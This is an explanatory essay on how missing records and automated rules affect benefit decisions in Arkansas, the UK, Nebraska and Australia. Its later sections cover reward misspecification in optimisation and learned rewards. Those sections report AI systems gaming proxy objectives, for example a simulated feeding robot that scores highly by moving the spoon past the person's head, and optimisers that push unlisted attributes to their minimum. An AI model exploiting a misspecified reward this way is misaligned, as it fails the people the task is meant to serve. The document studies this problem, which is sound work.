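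Other accounts assign the blame differently. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which summarises a workshop of lawyers and technical experts, blames both problems on the framework behind the software and mentions coding errors separately. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* blames both on an oversight by the supplier. Zimmer's statements are more consistent with Legal Aid's handout, which lists both diagnoses among the factors that count.

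The coding error also makes Dobbs's case harder to interpret. A court ruling restored her hours, the state cut them again, and then officials quietly reinstated them at about the time they discovered the cerebral palsy error. De Liban suspects a connection but cannot prove one. Her case shows that the new system could cut 24 hours a week from someone whose needs had not changed, but it is poor evidence of harm from a missing field.

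### Fries's defence

Fries told The Guardian that the algorithm divides whatever care is available as fairly as possible. It sets the proportions between groups, while the state sets the hours. Fries does not claim that the algorithm calculates how much care a person needs. "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct," he said.

Suppose three people belong in groups with relative needs of 1, 2 and 3. If the state allows 10 hours per unit of need, they get 10, 20 and 30 hours. If it allows 5, they get 5, 10 and 15. The algorithm sets the ratios, and the state chooses the hours per unit. So if everyone gets too little care, Fries can fairly say that his algorithm is not the cause. But if the algorithm wrongly puts the neediest person in the middle group, that person loses a third of their hours under either budget. His defence does not cover such errors, which a misread answer can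 cause.

He also denies that leaving out diabetes was an error. He called the choice between the two versions "very, very marginal" and noted that New York uses the one without diabetes, though he had reported to the state that the version with diabetes was a slightly better match for Arkansas. His argument is reasonable for the population as a whole, but two versions can fit a population almost equally well on average while one consistently gives less to people with diabetes. Apparently no one in the state government had weighed the two versions before choosing one, since officials learned of the difference during a trial.

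In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Fries says he advises governments to let existing beneficiaries keep their hours, or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some discretion to change the results. He called Arkansas officials' decision not to take this advice "really stupid". An assessor with that discretion could have allowed for the amputation.

### What the courts decided

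At a federal trial in October 2016, Fries worked out by hand which group Ethel Jacobs, one of the beneficiaries, belonged in. His answer differed from the software's, which brought the missing diabetes factor to light, and the state restored her hours. According to the AI Now Institute, the problems with diabetes and cerebral palsy emerged only during litigation, after people had carefully examined the code and its documentation.

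In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the state had not properly explained to Jacobs why it was cutting her hours, but rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions. The court had earlier declined to stop the state from using the assessment.

Seven beneficiaries then sued in a state court, which temporarily stopped the state from cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%, the same as Dobbs's, and the court agreed that they faced irreparable harm.

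According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court found in May 2018 that the department had not given the public proper notice of the new algorithmic method, and barred its use until the department adopted it correctly. That ruling was narrower than The Guardian's description of the algorithm as "finally thrown out in 2018". The state could not simply go back to the old system, because the federal Medicaid agency refused to let nurses allocate hours at their own discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

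The department eventually adopted a new rule, the court lifted its ban, and in April 2019 the Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal as moot (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019, Justia). The state moved to a different system that year. De Liban told The Markup that the new eligibility assessment removed about 30% of beneficiaries from the programme. The lawsuits had largely challenged what the state told people about its method, so the state could still introduce another algorithm if it gave proper notice.

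Individual appeals achieved even less. At one point before the 2018 ruling, 196 people had appealed against their cuts and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural grounds. The low success rate doesn't show that the other 187 cuts were correct, because beneficiaries had little chance of finding a fault in the algorithm. According to Legal Aid's handout, the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they could not explain it. Each beneficiary received an 18-page report of the assessment and could look for wrong answers, but an amputee who read "foot problems: none" would find nothing false to correct. Even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else, according to Tech Policy Press.

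### The same answers in five places

Osman and colleagues ran a real person's anonymised answers through all five eligibility algorithms. The person had received home care in Missouri for years, until the state changed its algorithm and found them ineligible. They needed hands-on help with hygiene and with dressing their lower body, someone to set things up for bathing and using the toilet, and a great deal of help with housework and shopping. They had had a stroke, were incontinent, and had constant balance problems and severe pain. Their diagnoses included diabetes, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

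| Place | interRAI questions used | How a person qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 72 | Fits one of four profiles | Eligible |
| Mississippi | 48, plus 23 of its own | 50 points | Eligible, with 87.5 |
| New Jersey | 11, plus one of its own | Fits one of three profiles | Ineligible |
| Missouri | 57 | 18 points | Ineligible, with 9 |
| Washington, DC | 31 | 9 points | Ineligible, with 7 |

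The answers were identical, so the differences come entirely from how each algorithm uses them. The interRAI form has more than 250 questions, and every algorithm ignores most of them. None counts housework, only one counts shopping, and three leave out the whole section on diagnoses. An algorithm can also discard an answer by setting a minimum rating for points. In Missouri, needing someone to set up or supervise a bath earns no points, the same as needing no help, because points for every daily activity except eating start at a rating of 3, "limited assistance".

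The number of questions does not determine how generous a system is. New Jersey uses the fewest, but accepts anyone who needs limited assistance with three of the daily activities on its list. In Washington, DC, the same three needs earn only 3 of the 9 points required. To qualify there on three activities alone, a person must be rated 5, "maximal assistance", on each.

Osman and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are political and budgetary tools, and that there is no such thing as a good one. Federal law limits this kind of home care to people who would otherwise need an institution, but lets each state define that standard. In their view, states present this choice as a technical measurement of need and often treat the formula as a supplier's trade secret, so the public cannot debate who should qualify. Missouri, which did publish its algorithm, applies more generous criteria for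 nursing home admission than for home care, although both rest on the same regulations. Vincent Mor, a health policy professor and interRAI member, has likewise called the amount of care "as much a political as a service administration issue".

The comparison supports them on thresholds. No measurement can establish that 18 points is the right number, and a state with less money, or less willingness to spend it, will choose a higher one. Thresholds differ between states, as tax rates do, and that variation alone does not show that any state ranks its own residents badly. A state with a limited budget needs some rule for dividing it, and the nurses' discretion in Arkansas was also a kind of rule. State officials said this discretion was open to favouritism, though beneficiaries pointed out that the officials had offered no evidence of any.

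The political explanation also fits some failures better than others. A legislature might knowingly decide not to pay for help with housework, but it is hard to imagine one deciding that an amputee should count as having healthy feet. Changing the form could correct the error about amputees without any argument about money. It would not help the person in Missouri, whose needs were already on file but whose score was nine points short.

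## Benefit checks that treat a missing record as a disqualifying fact

In autumn 2025 the British government suspended child benefit for thousands of families because its travel data showed a parent leaving the country but had no record of a return. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC looked for parents who had moved away. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and later accepted 59% of them as eligible.

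Once HMRC has approved a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16. It relies on parents to report changes, so it assumes nothing has changed when they report nothing. Some parents move abroad without telling HMRC, and it originally estimated that this cost £10 million to £30 million a year. HMRC used travel data to find these parents, but here it made the opposite assumption about missing information, that a parent with no recorded return was probably still abroad.

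### From a flight to a suspended payment

The check worked like this:

1. Airlines send the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, the details of passengers due to fly to or from the UK.
2. HMRC gives the Home Office its claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office picks out those who appear to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC drops some of these matches, such as claimants who have died and government staff posted overseas.
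4. HMRC stops paying the remaining claimants and writes to them. They have a month to prove that they live in the UK.
5. If HMRC accepts the evidence, it resumes the payments. If a claimant doesn't reply, it ends them.

HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a GP. It told the National Audit Office that staff, rather than an automated system, decided to suspend each payment. But HMRC suspended payments in all 23,794 of these enquiries, so having a person decide gave claimants little protection.

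The travel data had known gaps. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses for data sharing. The Home Office therefore relied on airlines' passenger details, which show who intended to fly. A parent who cancelled a holiday because a child fell ill could appear to have left the UK, with no flight home on record.

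In Northern Ireland, travel records could also miss people who flew home through Dublin. Suppose a mother in Newry flies from Belfast to Málaga, returns on a flight to Dublin and drives home. The airline reports her departure to the Home Office because she leaves from a UK airport, but the Home Office receives no details of her return flight because it lands in Ireland. The UK and Ireland share a Common Travel Area, in which their citizens can move freely, and nobody records her crossing the land border, so the Home Office's data still shows her in Spain.

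About 800 of the claimants whose payments HMRC suspended lived in Northern Ireland. HMRC could also suspend payments to a family from Kent who flew to France and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. The check used only flight data, so a missing return record was no evidence that the family was still abroad. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived without further enquiries.

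### What changed after the pilot

HMRC had tested the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants between March and December 2024. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff looked up each match in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax system and removed 12% because those people still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the 3,656 claimants who remained after its early checks.

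Of the matches HMRC investigated, 54% were ineligible, and these ineligible claimants made up about 1.1% of the original sample. Even if the check missed some people who had left, a missing return record raised the chance that a claimant was ineligible from perhaps one or two in a hundred to more than one in two. That is strong evidence, but it was still wrong for nearly half of the people flagged.

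For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Staff agreed to this change at a workshop in May 2025. An internal audit later found that nobody senior was responsible for the project and that HMRC had not formally assessed the risk.

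When the rollout began, the Home Office also started searching for absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only later. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to most European countries an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. The pilot form had 14 questions.

By mid-October, large numbers of claimants were calling. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, brought back a simpler payroll check, and let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK.

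| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

(The payroll check's share in the pilot is 13% here because the table leaves out 79 matches that HMRC removed for other reasons.)

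Moving the payroll check to a later stage cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people whom that check removed. The move did stop payments to 5,327 people whom HMRC could have cleared from its own records. If the check had come first and removed the same people, HMRC would still have suspended payments to 8,829 eligible claimants.

HMRC attributes the fall to telephone confirmation, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably made it easier for claimants to show they were eligible. HMRC also gave claimants the benefit of the doubt in the simpler payroll check, so some of the people it cleared may have left the country. The longer search period may also have contributed to the fall, because an absence four years ago is weak evidence of where a parent lives now. In some cases the child was born after the absence.

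There may also be errors in the other direction. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so the ineligible group may include parents who live in the UK but could not cope with 73 questions. An unanswered letter is a second missing record. A parent who has emigrated is unlikely to answer it, but so is one who is ill or has moved within the same town.

HMRC finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It cannot calculate how long the average family waited for its money. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

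### The savings and the redesign

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, compared with the £128 million it had expected for the year. It based the figure on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. A family with one child receives £27.05 a week, or about £1,400 a year, so the estimate apparently includes several years of payments that HMRC would otherwise have made. That is reasonable if nobody would have discovered these cases for years, but the total depends heavily on that assumption. HMRC had projected from the pilot that it would save £366 million over five years, a return of about £14 for every £1 spent.

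The case for suspending payments first was that so many of the people matched in the pilot were ineligible. But waiting a month would have cost little. An extra month of benefit for the 9,010 people HMRC found ineligible would have been about £1.1 million if each had one child and £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC could have tried to recover that money, and 14,156 eligible claimants would have had a chance to reply before losing any benefit.

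In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC gives claimants a month to reply. It suspends payments only if they do not, and then waits another month before making a final decision. HMRC has also moved the payroll check back to the start of the process, cut the number of documents it requires from four to two, and added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data. It excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. HMRC started with 50 new enquiries a week, compared with more than 5,000 in the busiest week of 2025.

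### Nebraska's search for the medically frail

In the United States, a 2025 law requires many low-income adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to get or keep Medicaid, unless they are exempt. Most states must start in January 2027. Nebraska began on 1 May 2026 with new applicants and on 1 July with people already enrolled. The rule covers about 70,000 people there, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*, and the state expected about 72% would not need to do anything because databases already showed that they worked or were exempt. That left nearly 20,000 who might have to supply information.

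One exemption covers people who are "medically frail" because of disability, addiction, a disabling mental disorder, or serious or complex illness. Nebraska looks for them in claims, the bills that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies send to Medicaid. *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that the state has published an index of thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes. Before an enrollee's renewal, the state checks their claims for these codes and automatically exempts them if it finds the right ones. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) gives the example of a cancer diagnosis combined with recent hospital stays or orders for medical equipment.

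If the state finds no such codes and no other evidence of an exemption, an enrollee can fill in a form describing the condition and naming the doctor who treats it. When the rule began, Nebraska did not require a doctor's note. Asking the enrollee about a missing code is better than suspending benefits immediately, as HMRC did. But an enrollee whose status the state cannot verify will lose coverage if they don't supply the information within 30 days, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

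KFF lists several reasons why a frail person may have no qualifying code. New enrollees have no claims history, and someone with a chronic illness may not have seen a doctor recently. Doctors may leave a condition uncoded, as the validation studies of diagnosis codes found, or use a code that is not in the index. A bill may not have arrived yet.

Claims are also a poor record of what people can do. One code could help identify people who need help with daily activities, but KFF notes that doctors rarely use it, partly because they have no financial incentive to. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* adds that most states adapted their methods from tools for predicting deaths or medical spending. Such methods could miss a man who cannot stand for long because of back pain, since he may cost Medicaid very little and be in no danger of dying.

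### How far back the state looks

Whether the state finds a code depends partly on how many months of claims it searches. *Data and Analytic Approaches for Medical Frailty Exemptions* (Esty, Katch and colleagues, 2026) presents a preliminary analysis by researchers at Harvard. They chose 7,171 diagnosis codes for conditions that are likely to last at least six months, are not easily curable, and either need continuing care or limit what a person can do. For most codes, their main rule required one hospital stay or two outpatient visits on different days. They also tried a looser rule requiring only one claim.

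| Months of claims searched | Share identified as frail, main rule | Share identified, one claim enough |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| 12 | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 18.0% |

Under the main rule, a 24-month search would identify nearly 9 million people and a three-month search about 3.3 million. Some people with a two-year-old code will have recovered, so the highest figure is not necessarily the most accurate. But recovery can hardly explain why the count falls by 1.5 million when the search is shortened from six months to three, since the researchers chose conditions that usually last longer than that. Most of those 1.5 million people are presumably still ill but have too few recent claims.

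Slow billing makes the shorter searches worse. According to state officials cited in *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* (McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026), pharmacy claims sometimes reach them within days or weeks, but claims for visits take about three months at best and, for some services, six months to a year or more. A state that searched only the last three months could miss nearly all of that period's visits. *Data and Analytic Approaches for Medical Frailty Exemptions* (Brykman, 2026), a guide for states, also warns that doctors and hospitals may take up to 12 months to submit their data.

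NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes Eli McCreary of Omaha, who learned in June that he had kidney cancer. A hospital then told him he was no longer insured, and he says a call-centre worker told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests. The state may well not have received the bills for his new cancer diagnosis in time, but slow billing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because McCreary also had diabetes and chronic lung disease and had been in treatment for addiction until March.

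### Who has lost coverage

In September 2026, Nebraska released its first figures on why people had lost or been refused Medicaid under its new work reporting requirement. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 such people. Of those who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had failed to provide the information the state asked for. Among new applicants the share was 84%, but the state put another 4,434 unsuccessful applicants under "any other reason", which could include many more paperwork problems.

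Some of the people in the 92% may not have been eligible. Someone who has found a job with health insurance may ignore the letter, as may someone who knows they do not meet the requirement. The state has not found out which of them qualify. Nebraska's health department calls the launch "very successful" and told NPR that 93% of existing enrollees kept their coverage and that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or were exempt. Those figures are compatible with the Georgetown ones because most people never had to prove anything.

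The automatic checks worked well for people with recorded wages. Of the 2,449 enrollees who kept coverage because of work or similar activity, 97% did so by earning at least $580 a month, which a state can often confirm from income databases. Of everyone who kept coverage, about 61% were exempt, mainly because they were parents or medically frail.

Earlier programmes had the same weakness. McIntyre and colleagues report that when Arkansas introduced a Medicaid work requirement and New Hampshire prepared to, the states automatically cleared half to two-thirds of the people affected. Most of the others in Arkansas lost coverage, and most in New Hampshire were due to lose it before the state suspended the policy. After a pandemic-era ban on removals ended in 2023, states removed 25 million people from Medicaid, about seven in ten of them for procedural reasons such as incomplete paperwork.

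### What the federal rule asks states to find

A federal rule issued in June 2026 makes claims less useful. According to a second KFF briefing with the same main title, states must search the previous 12 months of claims before they ask a person for information, and may not consider anything older. In the Harvard analysis, shortening the period from 24 months to 12 removed about 2.1 million people from the count. The government's reason is that old information may not reflect someone's current condition, which is true of many illnesses but is a weak reason to ignore an amputation from three years ago.

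The rule also requires more than a diagnosis: the condition must significantly impair the person's ability to work or do the other qualifying activities. Claims have no field for this impairment. States can try to estimate it from hospital stays, prescriptions and equipment orders, but the estimates will tend to miss people whose condition stops them working without sending them to hospital. States can also ask doctors, but when New Hampshire did so under its earlier programme, some primary care doctors resisted signing forms that declared their patients unable to work.

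Throughout 2027, a state that has no reliable information may accept a person's own statement that they are medically frail. From January 2028, it may do so only once during the person's period of enrolment. Suppose a woman with severe depression, whose doctor has never entered a diagnosis code for it, declares her condition when she applies. At a later renewal the state will need data or documents, even though neither her condition nor her record has changed. States must also recheck each person's frailty at least every 12 months, even if the condition is permanent.

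These dates may still change. Tradeoffs reports that Democratic-led states have sued over the definition of frailty. On 13 November, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, offered states a transition period until the end of June 2027. During that period, states can run the checks without ending or denying anyone's coverage solely for failing the work requirement. States have until 11 December 2026 to decide whether to start enforcement in January, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*.

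### Invented, unprocessed and outdated values

In other benefit systems, the problem was a wrong value rather than a blank. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly earnings they had declared while on benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights.

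Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no earnings. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, or A$500 a fortnight on average. The Robodebt system would apply that average to the 13 fortnights on benefits, count A$6,500 as undeclared earnings, and demand repayment of some of the benefits. The average gives the right total for the year, but entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

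Robodebt was a form of imputation in which officials treated the estimate as a fact and left people to disprove it, sometimes years later. Marking the fortnightly figure as an estimate would have helped only if officials had been willing to act on that label.

A form can also be missing from a benefits agency's system when it is already in the office. If the agency suspends a payment because it thinks the form has not come back, it has confused "not yet entered" with "never returned". The Otago Daily Times article *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that a 2026 review found about $2.5 million in payment errors at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. The total does not show how many of the errors, if any, came from unprocessed forms.

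The American SAVE service (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which agencies use to check citizenship and immigration status, can fail even when the field is filled in. Some of its information comes from Social Security records. A person may get a Social Security number as a foreign resident and become a citizen ten years later, but the record can still list them as a noncitizen if nobody updates it. The entry was correct when it was made, so a search for blanks or placeholders will not find the error. The date of the last update would be more useful, because a caseworker could see that a "not a citizen" entry from 2009 needs checking.

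### Separating the gap from the decision

Imagining complete records helps separate the effects of missing data from those of policy. HMRC would have known about the mother's drive home from Dublin and left her payments alone. Nebraska would exempt the man with back pain if he met the legal definition, but a healthy person who worked 60 hours a month could still lose coverage. Congress chose the 80-hour requirement, and better data would only help the state apply it more accurately. McIntyre and colleagues find that all but a small share of current enrollees meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption, so most of the avoidable losses should come from eligible people who cannot prove it.

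An agency can also help by leaving the records as they are and changing the decision. A state that accepts the transition period CMS has offered will have the same gaps in its claims in March 2027 as it would have had otherwise, but nobody will lose coverage because of those gaps alone. HMRC's month of notice similarly changes who bears the cost while the facts are uncertain.

Better use of existing data can also help. After the pandemic, federal specialists helped some states improve their automatic renewals. McIntyre and colleagues report that the share of people renewed automatically rose by 21.6 percentage points relative to other states, and that procedural denials fell by 8.3 points. People don't have to prove facts that are already in government records when those records are used for renewals, although this doesn't help when the information was never recorded.

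Several of the gaps in these programmes involved information that the government already held but did not use. HMRC had the payroll records of the 5,327 people it later cleared, but skipped the payroll check because it lacked trained staff. Under the June rule, a state might have an 18-month-old code for multiple sclerosis on file and still have to ask the patient for proof, because the rule forbids it to look that far back.

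## How optimisation treats a feature its objective leaves out

A program that predicts medical spending will give the man with back pain a low rating, however much help he needs. Filling every gap in his record would not correct the rating, because the program would still be predicting spending. Its objective has no term for need, and this omission affects how it scores everyone.

### Need that leaves no bill

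*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program of this kind, which American health systems used to choose patients for care management, a service that gives people with complex illnesses extra help. The program used each patient's predicted medical costs as a risk score. The academic hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with measures of how ill they were.

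At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. If a patient needs an operation and never gets it, nobody sends a bill, so unmet need looks the same as no need. Like under-reporting, this produces false zeros, but here they are in the outcome the model learns to predict, so even a perfect prediction of costs would give that patient too low a score.

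The researchers calculated that Black patients would make up 46.5% of those above the threshold, instead of 17.7%, if the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. In a separate test, they trained new models on the same data and changed only the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

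The new label also has blanks, because the count of conditions depends on diagnosis codes, but the label is still closer to what the hospital wanted to know.

Adding more predictors can make matters worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits this case, argues that developers should drop a predictor if, given the others, it is related to the proxy and to the true outcome in opposite directions. Distance from a hospital could be such a predictor. People who live far away may be slightly sicker but get less treatment and so cost less. A model trained to predict costs would then give them lower scores.

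### A feature left out has weight zero

The hospital's program made predictions for people to act on. Other systems choose actions themselves, by looking for the one with the highest reward. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, use a common form of reward, a weighted sum:

$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots + \theta_n f_n(s)$$

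Here $s$ is a state of the world, each $f_i$ measures one feature of it, and each $\theta_i$ is the weight of that feature.

Suppose the home-care agency uses a program to plan its visits. The reward is 10 points per visit minus 1 point per mile driven. Clients also like to see the same carer each time, but nobody put that into the reward.

| | Visits | Miles | Clients who see their usual carer | Reward |
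|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 | 31 | 18 | 169 |
| Plan B | 20 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

The program chooses plan B, which saves one mile and sends 18 clients a stranger. It would still choose plan B if the number were 1,800. Leaving a feature out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so no loss in that feature, however large, can outweigh a gain elsewhere. With a weight of 1 point per client, plan A would win by 187 to 170.

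This is the closed-world assumption applied to values: whatever the designer did not list counts for nothing. It is safe only if the designer would have listed every feature that mattered, and the zero does not show whether the agency decided that familiar carers were unimportant or never thought about them. (Omission is only one way to get a reward wrong; a 2022 taxonomy by Alexander Pan and others covers several.)

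### Why optimising is worse than ignoring

A manager who drew up the rota without thinking about familiar carers would still send many clients their usual one, out of habit or by chance. The program compares thousands of plans and picks the one that scores highest, so a client keeps the usual carer only where that adds no miles. How much harm this does depends on whether cutting mileage conflicts with keeping the same carer. If carers mostly lived near their regular clients, shorter routes would tend to keep them together, and the omission might do no harm.

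Features compete whenever they draw on the same limited resource. Suppose 10 units are divided between two goods, $x$ and $y$, and the true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before.

| $x$ | $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The even split is best. A system that maximises $x$ alone ends in the last row and loses 29% of the value. Most of that loss comes late. Moving the first three units from $y$ to $x$ lowers the value by 0.23, while moving the last tenth of a unit lowers it by 0.30. A weak optimiser with the same faulty objective would do little harm if it stopped at $x = 8$.

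Early results can look good. If the system starts with 1 unit of $x$ and 9 of $y$, the value is 4.00, and shifting units to $x$ raises the value until the split is even. Someone who tested the system only up to that point would conclude that the objective worked.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The objective is fixed and includes only $J < L$ of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute increases $C(s)$, which leaves less room to raise the others.

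They first show that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise a mentioned attribute, and score better, so the state would not be final. This is why $y$ ends at zero in the square-root example.

Such a state may still be tolerable, as 3.16 is. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the true value $U$ eventually falls below any level $u$ that anyone cares to name:

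1. For every $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$.
2. The lower limit of some unmentioned attribute is low enough.

The square-root example fails the second condition because $y$ cannot go below zero. If $y$ were a family's savings, it might have no such floor, since savings can turn into debt. Where both conditions hold, the result does not depend on which attributes the designer mentions or which algorithm does the optimising. The first condition is likely to hold where each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less value than the last.

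Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Raising the first two and lowering the other two until all four reach 5 brings the total to 20, the highest possible. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the first two are about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. The objective has risen from 2 to 14.1.

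Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS were positive about the paper overall, but one concern was whether its results apply to current real-world settings. The results depend heavily on the assumptions that every attribute competes for the same resource, that optimisation continues without limit, and that nobody ever revises the objective. The last assumption doesn't fit companies, which often revise their ranking formulas.

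The paper's remedy, based on that last point, is for the designer to regularly replace the objective with one that mentions the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource. In the square-root example, a designer who starts from 1 and 9 would have the system maximise $x$ until the split is even, then stop it. This works only if the designer can see $y$ and the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the designer to react.

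Another remedy is to make the system hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown.

### When the reward is learned

Designers who cannot write down a reward often train a model to infer one from people's choices. A person compares two recordings of a system's behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual assumption is that the chance of picking B is

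$$P(B \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

and the training procedure looks for the reward $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward model had every feature that determined the choices it learned from, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When they hid the food from the reward model, success fell to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth, but it spilled the food.

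A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, although it could not observe the food either. The missing information therefore prevented the reward model from learning what the task was, but did not prevent the robot from doing it.

The learned reward put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and on a joint angle and two parts of the arm's movement that had nothing to do with the true reward. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar shift in regressions, from under-reported features to better-recorded ones. In ordinary linear regression, if the true reward is $\theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2$ and the model cannot see $f_2$, the weight it learns for $f_1$ is

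$$\hat\theta_1 = \theta_1 + \theta_2\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average change in $f_2$ when $f_1$ rises by one unit in the training data. Suppose getting the spoon to the mouth is worth 1 point and eating the food is worth 10, and that in the training data 90% of the spoons that reach the mouth deliver food. The model learns that reaching the mouth is worth $1 + 10 \times 0.9 = 10$ points. That is a fair average for the training data, but a robot that arrives with an empty spoon also gets 10 points when it deserves 1.

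A hand-written reward that omits food gives it no weight, while a learned reward that omits food gives that weight to whatever features usually accompany it. The learned reward is better as long as food and those features occur together. Optimisation tends to separate them, because the robot needs only the accompanying features to earn reward, and they are easier to produce than food.

Problems also arose in a test where the reward model had all the relevant information. The model predicted 97.6% of new choices correctly, yet the feeding robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time. The model had learned to reward moving the spoon towards the face and past it, so the robot could score well by moving the spoon behind the person's head. The choices in these experiments came from a formula rather than from people, whose choices are less consistent.

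### Treating an unmentioned feature as unknown

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, avoids reading an omission as a zero. It treats the reward that a designer wrote, $\tilde\theta$, only as evidence about the reward the designer wanted, $\theta^*$. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain, designers usually adjust a reward by trial and error until the system behaves well in the setting where they test it. The method therefore assumes

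$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\left(\theta^{*\top} F\right)$$

where $F$ lists how much of each feature to expect in the test setting when the system optimises $\tilde\theta$. The better the resulting behaviour is by the designer's true standards, the more likely the designer was to settle on that reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

$$P(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta) \propto P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*)\,P(\theta^*)$$

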